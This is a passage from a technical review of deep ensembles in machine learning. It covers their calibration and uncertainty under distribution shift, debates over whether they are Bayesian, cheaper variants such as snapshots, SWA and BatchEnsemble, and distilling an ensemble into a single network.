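Ensembles had the lowest calibration error on badly damaged photographs, but dropout was better calibrated on the advertising data. On the Brier score, which also rewards informative predictions, the ensemble had the best (lowest) median on all three data sets, with 0.299 on CIFAR-10, 0.667 on ImageNet and 0.366 on ad clicks. Dropout's median on ImageNet was 0.754, worse than the single network's 0.733, even though dropout's calibration error was less than half the single network's. On the newsgroup posts, only the ensemble had consistently higher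 entropy for the unfamiliar topics.

Other methods sometimes beat the ensemble. Variational inference did best on rotated and translated MNIST digits, but it did very badly at predicting ad clicks and was hard to get working on ImageNet. On the ad data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical entries were random.

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so Ovadia and colleagues also tried single networks with twice as many filters. These were no better under moderate or strong shift, although larger single networks were more competitive with ensembles in later work. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks.

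The ensemble was the best method in a test on DNA, but it was still unreliable. Classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria received sequences from those ten and from 60 others. Among sequences classified with at least 90% confidence, the ensemble was right less than 65% of the time.

### What random starts add

In a network's loss landscape, each point is one setting of all the weights, and the height is the training loss. Training moves downhill, and the random start determines which of many valleys it ends in. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether networks in different valleys make different predictions.

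"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" (2019) compared separately trained networks with variations on a single one. The variations came from dropping units, adding random noise to the weights, moving the weights in random directions, and saving snapshots during one training run. Many of the variations had quite different weights from the original but gave similar predictions. Separately trained networks differed far more in their predictions, even when equally accurate.

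Making a network worse can also increase disagreement, so Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes with 90% accuracy. Changing its answer at random on 5.6% of the images lowers its accuracy to 85%. A second network that is also 90% accurate but makes independent mistakes would disagree with the first on 18.9% of the images. Real networks trained from different starts did not reach this ideal, but they came closer to it than any of the variations did. Their advantage was larger on harder data sets and with stronger networks.

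Separate training runs also disagreed more than snapshots from a single run on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers. On a measure of disagreement like the one in the entropy split, five separate runs scored 0.384, five snapshots from one run scored 0.153, and five networks with the simplest kind of noise scored 0.034. This helps explain the results under shift. If all the members extrapolate in the same way, they will be overconfident on the same images, and averaging will not correct their overconfidence.

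A random seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. When Fort and colleagues varied these separately, both increased the ensemble's diversity, but the starting weights mattered more.

The picture of separate valleys is a simplification. A straight line between two trained networks crosses a region of high loss, but researchers have found curved paths between them along which the loss stays low. Networks along such a path have nearly the same accuracy but make different predictions.

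### Is it Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that it approximates Bayesian averaging well, often better than methods that are called Bayesian. Two settings of the weights that give the same predictions add little more to the Bayesian average than one would. If we can train only a few networks, it is therefore better to take them from different valleys of the loss surface than to describe one valley in detail, as variational inference usually does.

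In a test on a small regression problem, 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, gave a nearly exact answer. The average of 50 separately trained networks came closer to that answer than variational inference did. Variational inference was much too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples hardly improved its result.

They also proposed MultiSWAG, which combines the two approaches. It fits a bell-shaped distribution around each separately trained solution and draws 20 networks from each distribution. MultiSWAG was clearly better than a plain deep ensemble on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images. It needs no extra training time, but prediction takes much longer.

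The main objection to calling deep ensembles Bayesian is that they give each network the same weight, whatever the posterior probability of its valley. Suppose one valley holds 90% of the posterior probability and predicts rain with probability 0.8, while the other holds 10% and predicts it with probability 0.3. The Bayesian prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If training ends in each valley half the time, the ensemble's prediction approaches 0.55 as networks are added. McAfee and Barnes (2025) review this dispute in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* and conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense, because even an infinitely large one does not converge to the posterior.

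In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) try to connect the two more formally by treating both as ways of optimising a probability distribution over weights. They use this to design ensembles whose networks interact during training and provably converge to a well-defined optimum. According to McAfee and Barnes, though, methods with such guarantees have not beaten plain ensembles in practice.

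*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that deep ensembles are exactly Bayesian, whereas others had considered them non-Bayesian or only approximately Bayesian. In empirical Bayes, the data determine the prior as well as the posterior. An unrestricted prior chosen to fit the data puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights, so the posterior is the same as the prior and averaging over it is exact. However, such a prior doesn't describe beliefs held before seeing the data.

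Wilson and Izmailov make a good case that an ensemble's prediction can be close to the Bayesian one. But the share of networks favouring an answer need not equal its posterior probability. If four of five networks predict rain, the fifth may have ended in a low-loss region whose posterior probability is much higher or lower than one in five.

### When averaging harms calibration

Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence. This improved calibration in the early experiments, where most networks were overconfident, but it worsens calibration when the networks are already calibrated or underconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) examined this problem and how to correct it.

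Suppose three networks sort images into two classes. Each is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8, so each is perfectly calibrated. Their mistakes are independent.

- On 52% of images, all three choose the same class. The average probability is 0.8, but the choice is right 98.5% of the time.
- On the other 48%, two networks outvote one. The average for the majority's class is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6, but that class is right 80% of the time.

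The ensemble is right on 89.6% of images, but its average confidence is 70.4%, so averaging has raised the calibration error from zero to 19.2%. Now suppose the same networks always give their chosen class a probability of 0.98, so that each is overconfident by 18 percentage points. The averages become 0.98 and 0.66, and averaging lowers the calibration error from 18% to 7%.

Rahaman and Thiery prove a general version for two classes. They measure overconfidence by the expected value of (y − p)² − p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the first class and y is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. This score is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. When networks are averaged, the score of the combined prediction equals the members' average score minus twice the variance of their predictions. So if calibrated networks disagree at all, their average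 is underconfident. Statisticians had proved similar results for combined forecasts by 2013, as Schulz, Köhler and Lerch (2026) note in *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*.

The remedy is to average first and then fit one temperature to the average. In the first case above, a temperature of 1/3 turns 0.8 into 0.985 and 0.6 into 0.77, which reduces the calibration error to 1.4%. Scaling each network before averaging is the wrong order, as Rahaman and Thiery's results on CIFAR-100 show:

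| Predictions | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Average of the networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single network, scaled | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Average, then scaled | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Underconfident networks are common because of mixup, a popular training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. When networks were trained with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, calibration error rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for an ensemble of four and 13.9% for an ensemble of fifteen, even though the Brier score kept improving. On noisy test images, calibration error was 6.6% for a single network, 15.1% for the ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble with a temperature fitted after averaging. Temperature scaling can still calibrate an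 ensemble under some distribution shift, but this result covers only one kind of noise.

For numerical forecasts, Schulz and colleagues suggest averaging quantiles instead of probabilities. Suppose two networks forecast bell curves with means of 7 and 10 and standard deviations of 1. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.8. Averaging the quantiles (the two medians, the two 90th percentiles and so on) gives a single bell curve centred on 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. On twelve benchmark data sets, quantile averaging often did better, especially in versions that also adjust the width using held-out data. Under distribution shift, however, the simple version discards the gap between the two means, which may be the only sign that the input is unfamiliar.

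### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

People usually choose temperature and other settings for a single network and then apply them to the whole ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, call the resulting loss of performance the "ensemble optimality gap". For example, a single network should stop training when it starts to overfit, but some overfitting may be worthwhile in an ensemble because averaging cancels part of the error and the networks become more diverse.

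Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this on image, graph, tabular and text classification. Choosing settings by the whole ensemble's performance generally matched or improved on choosing them for each network, but the gain varied a lot. The benefit was clearest for temperature and for when to stop training, and tuning either one jointly takes little compute. For weight decay, the gains were mostly in calibration, and finding the best value requires training a full ensemble for each candidate.

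Joint tuning also requires examples that several networks have not trained on. Holding out the same group for every network leaves each with less training data. Holding out a different group for each network uses all the data, but then no two networks can be tested together on examples new to both. Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend partly overlapping groups as a compromise.

The same problem arises in medical imaging, where many researchers reuse networks from cross-validation as an ensemble to avoid extra training. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours, trains five networks by default, each without a different fifth of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) checked 14 papers on uncertainty in such outlines. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation networks. Disagreement between such networks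 may mean only that one of them never trained on a rare condition. The disagreement is also hard to check against the labelled cases, because four of the five networks trained on each case. For this reason, *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) trained three new networks on one fixed split to study brain tumours. Each took about 29 hours to train.

Kirscher and colleagues compared an ensemble of five cross-validation networks with a deep ensemble of five networks trained on all the data. The networks drew outlines on MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina, and the two ensembles were about equally accurate. The deep ensemble had lower calibration error on all three types of image (16.7% compared with 19.3%, 18.3% with 19.6%, and 17.9% with 20%). It was also slightly better at identifying poor outlines, but none of those differences was statistically significant.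 Under distribution shift, neither ensemble was consistently better.

On the CT scans and retinal photographs, the cross-validation networks' uncertainty matched disagreement among human experts slightly better than the deep ensemble's did. Each cross-validation network also had 20% less training data, so the cause of the calibration gap is unclear. Cross-validation networks are therefore a usable but somewhat worse substitute for a deep ensemble.

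### Disagreement in a warming climate

McAfee and Barnes studied a gradual distribution shift that matters outside benchmarks. They trained networks to predict El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead from three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds. The data came from a climate model, so the correct answers were available even for future years. They trained one ensemble of 100 networks on simulated years from 1850 to 1949 and two more on longer periods, then tested all three on separate simulations that ran to 2098.

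As the simulated climate moved away from the training years, the networks' errors grew and so did their disagreement. The average entropy of the individual networks, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, became less reliable and sometimes behaved counterintuitively. Someone relying on a single network's confidence could therefore have missed the growing errors.

McAfee and Barnes measured disagreement by the variance of the predicted probabilities, summed over the classes. This sum equals the ensemble's improvement in Brier score over the average of its members' scores, by the same algebra as Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. Disagreement grew with the shift, so the benefit of averaging did too. On familiar years, performance levelled off at about 10 to 20 networks, somewhat more than the usual five.

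Disagreement also fell when the networks had more years of training data. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, but the spread from dropout with a fixed rate may not. However, all the networks learned from one climate model. If that model misrepresents how the Pacific will respond to warming, their forecasts may agree and still be wrong for the real ocean.

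## Cheaper substitutes for independent training, from 2017

An ensemble of M separately trained networks needs M times as much training and memory as one network, and M times as much computation per prediction. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports that four copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 took 75 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 15 for one copy, and had 44.7 million parameters instead of 11.2 million. Those increases are manageable, but some networks take weeks to train or barely fit in memory. Since 2017, researchers have tried to get several members from one training run or one set of weights. These members have more in common than independently trained networks do, so they may also make more of the same mistakes.

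### Saving copies along the way

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Practitioners usually start with a high rate and lower it until the network settles in a valley of the loss landscape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, instead lower the rate several times within one run. They divide the run into M equal cycles, and within each cycle the rate is

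(α₀/2)·(1 + cos(πu))

where α₀ is the starting rate and u is the fraction of the cycle completed. With α₀ = 0.2, the rate is 0.1 halfway through and almost zero at the end. The program then saves a copy of the weights, called a snapshot, and jumps back to 0.2, which knocks the network out of its valley. For prediction, it averages the outputs of the snapshots.

The table gives percentage error rates on CIFAR-100. All three methods had the same total training time, so each separate run in the last column had only a fifth or a sixth of it.

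| Network | One ordinary run | Snapshots | Separate short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 24.5 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 23.6 | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| DenseNet-40 | 24.4 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| DenseNet-100 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.4 |

On CIFAR-10, snapshots did better than one ordinary run with all four designs, while the separate short runs did worse. Snapshots benefit from the training in earlier cycles, but this also makes them alike. *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) notes that early snapshots tend to be less accurate and late ones highly correlated. Snapshots save only training time. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that memory use and the computation needed for prediction still grow with every member.

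Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from different points in a training run instead of averaging predictions, so only one network has to be stored and run. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues introduced it in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), and reported better accuracy on new data with almost no extra computation during training. Suppose a network has one weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², and training keeps moving w between 2 and 4. Each of those values has a loss of 1, but their average, 3, has a loss of zero.

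Weight averaging works only if the averaged weights lie in the same low-loss region. Two separately trained networks may have learned the same features in a different order, so that unit 1 detects stripes in one network and spots in the other. Averaging their weights would give a unit that detects neither well. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces weight averaging to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990, and suggests that it removes noise much as lowering the learning rate does. Because stochastic weight averaging (SWA) produces a single network, it provides no measure of disagreement between networks, as an ensemble would.

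SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, restores the disagreement between networks by drawing them from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the weights that training passes through. MultiSWAG applies this method to several solutions at once. Each network drawn needs its own run at prediction time, and the distribution takes a lot of memory. The version that Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues tested in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) records how the weights vary together in 20 directions, each of which takes as much space as a full set of weights.

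### Several members in one network

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all the members one shared matrix of weights per layer. Each member also has two short lists of its own, with one factor r for each input of the layer and one factor s for each output. A member's weight from input a to output b is

W(a, b) · r(a) · s(b)

If the shared weight is 2 and a member's factors are −1 and 0.5, that member's weight is −1.

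A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000,000 shared weights. Each member adds 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 factors, so four members need 1,008,000 numbers in total, 0.8% more than a single layer. Four independent layers need 4,000,000, or 300% more. The factors add proportionally more memory in narrow layers. With 32 inputs, 32 outputs and ten members, they add 640 numbers to 1,024 shared weights, or 63%.

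The program multiplies the inputs by r, applies the shared matrix, and multiplies the outputs by s, so it never has to build the members' matrices. But the scaled inputs differ between members, so the program must still apply the shared matrix to each member's inputs, which takes about as much arithmetic as running independent networks. The method is faster because a parallel processor can handle all the members in one batch. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times as fast as four independent networks.

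The saving in training time is less certain. Wen and colleagues divided each batch of examples among the members and trained the ensemble for 50% longer than a single network. Zamyatin and colleagues gave every example to every member, and training took 61 minutes, not much less than the 75 minutes for four independent networks.

In 2021, Marton Havasi and colleagues published MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output), which fits several subnetworks into one ordinary network. The network might take three images at once and return three predictions. During training the three images are unrelated, so each output has to learn to classify its own image and ignore the others. For prediction, the program supplies the same image three times and averages the three outputs. Training and prediction therefore need about as much computation and memory as a single network. However, the subnetworks share a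 fixed number of units, so the method should work best when the network has capacity to spare.

### A large network with a small partner

BatchEnsemble and MIMO usually require training from scratch, a drawback for anyone who wants to start from a pretrained model. In *Asymmetric Duos*, Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) leave the large model unchanged and add a much smaller one that typically needs only 10–20% as much computation. In one example, they pair a network that is 84.1% accurate on ImageNet with one that is 79.7% accurate and needs about a ninth of the computation.

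The pair's score for each class is a weighted sum of the two networks' logits, with weights chosen to minimise negative log-likelihood on held-out examples. Suppose the large network's logits are 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", which gives "cat" a probability of 62%. The small network's logits are 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". With weights of 1 for the large network and 0.3 for the small one, the totals are 2.0 and 1.8, so the answer is still "cat", but its probability falls to 55%. Equal weights would have changed the answer to "dog".

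Zhou and colleagues paired four large networks with many partner networks and tested the pairs on image classification. Accuracy rose on every data set when the partner used at least about 10% as much computation as the large network. Smaller partners sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. Even the smallest partners made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was also true when the large network alone chose the answer and the pair supplied only the confidence. Calibration error hardly changed, because temperature scaling had already reduced it. They did not test language or regression, so the same gains may not occur there.

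### How many independent networks is each method worth?

Ashukha and colleagues compared several methods using a score called the deep ensemble equivalent. They trained up to 128 independent networks of each design and measured the log-likelihood of ensembles of every size, after temperature scaling. A method's score is the size of the smallest independent ensemble that matches its log-likelihood, interpolated between whole numbers. If ten snapshots score 3, they do as well as three independent networks.

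| Network and data | 10 snapshots | 100 snapshots | 10 SWAG draws | 100 SWAG draws | 100 dropout runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 4.7 | 33.8 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 5.4 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

SWAG and dropout soon stop improving as members are added because all their members are close to one solution. Snapshot ensembles keep improving because the jumps in learning rate move the network to new solutions. On ImageNet, though, 50 snapshots performed only as well as 4.2 independently trained networks, which Ashukha and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of learning rates.

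These snapshots required extra training, whereas Huang and colleagues fitted all of theirs into one ordinary run. Each snapshot came from a cycle of 40 passes through the training data, so 100 of them took 4,000 passes. The same amount of training could produce ten independent VGG16 networks, but on CIFAR-100 the snapshots performed as well as 27. For ResNet-110, it could produce 13 independent networks, but the snapshots performed only as well as six. On average, snapshot methods matched independent networks on the CIFAR data with two to five times less training, but prediction could take up to 25 times as much computation, which makes them a poor choice for a model that handles millions of queries.

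Test-time augmentation was a strong competitor to independent training. Averaging one ResNet-50's predictions over 50 randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each ImageNet photograph gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.805 after temperature scaling. Ten independently trained networks that used only the central crop had the same score. The single network needed 50 runs per photograph instead of ten, but no extra training.

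All these scores are for familiar data, and Ashukha and colleagues did not test BatchEnsemble or MIMO.

### Do BatchEnsemble's members differ?

Wen and colleagues described BatchEnsemble as competitive with independent networks, but in January 2026 Zamyatin and colleagues reported that it behaves more like a single model. Both groups used four members on CIFAR-10. Disagreement in the table is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the mean entropy of their individual predictions, averaged over images.

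| Measurement | Single network | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2020 (%) | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Calibration error, 2020 (%) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy, 2026 (%) | 94.1 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Calibration error, 2026 (%) | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Calibration error on heavily damaged images, 2026 (%) | 32.3 | 25.1 | 30.8 | 20.6 |
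| Disagreement, 2026 | none | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Disagreement on heavily damaged images, 2026 | none | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |

In a smaller test on handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members had almost identical weights and almost never disagreed, even on pictures of clothing.

The 2020 results were already mixed. On CIFAR-100, independent networks improved on a single network by 2.7 percentage points in accuracy and 2.5 points in calibration error. BatchEnsemble achieved 2.0 points of the accuracy gain but only 0.4 points of the calibration gain. Wen and colleagues also measured diversity in the 2020 paper, although Zamyatin and colleagues write that they did not. Judged by how often members disagreed, BatchEnsemble was more diverse than dropout but less diverse than independent networks. With half of the training images or fewer, it was about as diverse as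 independent networks. With a tenth of the images, both were 76.8% accurate, compared with 69.4% for a single network.

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the conflict largely to scale, since the 2020 networks were wider and trained for much longer. They also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings open to independent networks. This restriction probably doesn't explain the result by itself. In a fully connected layer, dropout also multiplies weights by the kind of factors BatchEnsemble uses when it switches units off, yet its runs disagreed about ten times as much as BatchEnsemble's members.

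The factors' starting values may matter more. Wen and colleagues started each factor at +1 or −1 at random, so two members began with opposite signs on about half of their weights. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the factors from a normal distribution centred on 1, so two members began with opposite signs on fewer than one weight in ten. Neither paper compared the two choices.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) used random signs and reached a much more favourable conclusion. It tested ten-member ensembles on five tabular data sets (income, breast cancer, speech sounds, diabetes and Californian house prices) and two time series (electricity production and temperature). BatchEnsemble generally matched independent networks and sometimes beat them. However, a single network did about as well as either on several of the tabular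 sets, so a tie on those sets is weak evidence that BatchEnsemble can replace independent training.

The house-price results are more informative. Blørstad and colleagues moved the most extreme values of two important features from the training data to the test set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and independent networks, but to 0.54 for a single network and for dropout. The variance due to disagreement between members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for independent networks. The average squared error was only about 0.03, so both ensembles overstated their uncertainty, the independent networks by more. BatchEnsemble's smaller rise was therefore not obviously a fault, although the independent networks still had a slightly better negative log-likelihood.

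The two 2026 papers tested such different settings that both can be right. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that image networks make it hard for members to diverge because they apply the same weights all over a picture, but they concede that this does not explain the result on digits. Another difference is that the members' own factors and constants made up about 60% of all parameters in the house-price network but less than half a per cent in ResNet-18. The 2020 and 2026 results on CIFAR-10 do conflict, and this will remain unresolved until someone repeats the 2026 measurements with the larger networks and random signs.

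Having nearly identical members matters little when the only goal is better accuracy on familiar data, where SWA or a few snapshots may be enough. It is a serious problem when disagreement between members is used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Zamyatin and colleagues, like Fort and colleagues, tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on photographs of house numbers. With a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary test images, a single network also accepted 32% of the house numbers, BatchEnsemble 30% and independent networks 20%.

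## Distilling an ensemble into one network, from 2006

Distillation trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble, the teacher. Only the student is deployed, which avoids the computation of running the whole ensemble. Unlike snapshots and shared weights, distillation still requires training a full ensemble. It therefore answers only part of Netflix's objection to its prize-winning blend, because someone still has to build and retrain the teacher.

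In 2006, Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced a way to distil an ensemble into one network, which they called "model compression". They ran unlabelled examples through a large ensemble, recorded its scores and trained a small neural network to predict them. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) reports that the small networks had a thousandth of the ensembles' parameters and were often just as accurate. Some of the ensembles had thousands of simple members, according to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021).

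Ba and Caruana used the method to train a network with one very wide nonlinear layer to recognise speech sounds. Its error rate was 23.6% when trained on the correct labels and 20.0% when trained on the scores that nine deeper networks gave the same recordings. The nine networks together had an error rate of 18.5%. The wide network could therefore represent a better solution than the one it learned from the labels. Ba and Caruana attribute the remaining gap to a lack of unlabelled recordings, which forced them to reuse the nine networks' training data, where those networks are more likely to have overfitted.

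### Raising the temperature

A label says only that a photograph shows a car. A good classifier's probabilities also indicate that the car looks more like a truck than a carrot, but the probabilities of wrong classes are often so small that they hardly affect the student's training. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, enlarged them with the temperature T that later became the standard correction for overconfidence:

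1. Compute the teacher's probability for each class i from its logits z as qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), with T above 1. For an ensemble, average the members' probabilities.
2. Train the student to match these probabilities, using the same T in its own softmax.
3. If the correct labels are available, add the ordinary training loss at T = 1, usually with a smaller weight.
4. After training, run the student at T = 1.

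| Class | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Truck | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

Suppose a student gets the car's logit right but swaps the other two. The swap adds only 0.07 to its loss at T = 1 and 0.15 at T = 4. The derivatives with respect to the logits shrink roughly as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply this part of the loss by T² to keep it in balance with the loss from the labels. At T = 4, that raises the penalty for the swap to 2.5. At very high temperatures, the method becomes equivalent to matching the logits by squared error, which is what Ba and Caruana did.

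In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained on labels alone and 74 when it also learned from a larger network, which made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they raised the small network's bias for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

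The main experiment in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" used a speech recogniser close to the one in Android's voice search. The teacher was a deep ensemble of ten networks, and the student was a single network with the same design as each of the ten.

| System | Short sound segments classified correctly | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ten networks | 61.1% | 10.7% |
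| Distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The student kept 86% of the ensemble's gain on the sound segments, with a tenth of the computation per prediction. Both gained only 0.2 percentage points on words, or about 46 words in a test of 23,000.

### What the average hides

Suppose five networks classify a photograph of a mole. If all five give "benign" a probability of 0.8, the average is 0.8. If four give it a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0, the average is also 0.8. The student has the same target in both cases, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. By the entropy split, all 0.72 bits are aleatoric in the first case and epistemic in the second. A student trained on the average therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, although the ensemble can.

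In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) trained the student on the members' separate predictions instead. Their student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. The distribution has one positive number, α, for each class. Each class's mean probability is its α divided by the total of the αs, and a larger total means less spread. With two classes, αs of 80 and 20 give a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.04. αs of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.38, close to the 0.4 for the five networks when one disagrees.

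The student needs no extra outputs to predict a Dirichlet distribution. Each parameter α is the exponential of a logit, so the distribution's mean is the ordinary softmax prediction. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves that prediction unchanged, so an ordinary classifier makes no use of the constant, but here it sets the distribution's spread. Training adjusts the logits to maximize the likelihood of the ensemble members' predictions under the distribution.

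Malinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 100 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The last row of the table shows how well uncertainty scores separate unfamiliar photographs, taken from a collection of scenes, from familiar ones. Chance is 50%, and 100% means that every unfamiliar photograph scored higher than every familiar one. The uncertainty score is disagreement for the ensemble and for distribution distillation, and entropy for the other two.

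| Measurement | One network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Student of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| Calibration error (%) | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Detecting unfamiliar photographs (%) | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 83.8 |

A network trained on the average of the members' predictions recovered more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but none of its gain in detection. A network trained on the distribution of those predictions recovered about two-thirds of the gain in detection, but its negative log-likelihood was hardly better than an ordinary single network's. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the Dirichlet distribution is the wrong shape. For example, the members' predictions may fall into separate clusters, and a Dirichlet has to spread too widely to cover them.

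Another difficulty is that members tend to agree on the data they trained on, so those data contain little information about how they disagree elsewhere. On an artificial dataset of three spirals, the student's estimate of disagreement was too low in some regions far from the training points. Malinin and colleagues therefore added unlabelled inputs from outside the training data and used the ensemble's predictions for them as targets. For the CIFAR-100 student, adding images from CIFAR-10 raised detection from 83.8% to 86.5%.

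### Trouble with a thousand classes

Ensemble distribution distillation failed on larger problems. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales reported in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) that training did not begin to converge on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

They traced the failure to the unlikely classes. Suppose a member gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 evenly among the other 999. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss and an untrained student, the derivative for the likely class is about as large as those for the other 999 combined. The Dirichlet loss depends on the logarithm of every probability, and the logarithm of one in ten million is about −16. By the paper's formulas, the combined derivatives for the 999 unlikely classes are then about 1,150 times as large as the derivative for the likely one, so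 training mostly fits the student to how the members divide up negligible probabilities.

Their remedy is to summarise the members' predictions for each input by a Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and roughly the same spread, and to train the student to match it. The KL divergence from the student's distribution to this summary gives the likely class enough influence, but the divergence in the other direction has the same problem as before.

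With this change, a student distilled from ten ResNet-50s was 77.1% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 75.9% for one network and 79.0% for the ensemble. The student achieved 39% of the ensemble's gain, far less than in the speech experiment. A student trained on the average did about as well. On damaged photographs, the new student's calibration error was 4.5%, the same as the ensemble's, compared with 5.9% for the student trained on the average and 11.3% for one network. But the new student scored 53.2% for detecting photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, compared with 62.7% for the ensemble.

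Ryabinin and colleagues also distilled ten English-to-German translation models, which choose among 40,000 word pieces at each step. When the input was French, the ensemble's entropy detected the problem worse than chance, scoring 25.0%. Entropy was usually lower for French than for English, perhaps because the models copied the words. Disagreement scored 73.6% for the ensemble and 60.1% for the student. A student that had learned only the average prediction would have had no measure of disagreement, so it would not have detected this kind of input.

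### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues measured a student's accuracy separately from how often it gives the same answer as its teacher, two things earlier work had often conflated. Their teacher was an ensemble of five 56-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100. They tried many ways of altering and adding to the training images, and the best student agreed with the teacher on only 86% of test images. Students trained to copy a different ensemble often agreed with this one nearly as much, so much of the agreement arises because student and teacher are both right.

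The mismatch between student and teacher arose mainly because training failed to find the matching solution. A 20-layer student agreed with its 20-layer teacher on only 79% of the student's own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Lack of capacity does not explain the mismatch, because it also appeared when one network copied another of the same design. Training on more images helped only slightly.

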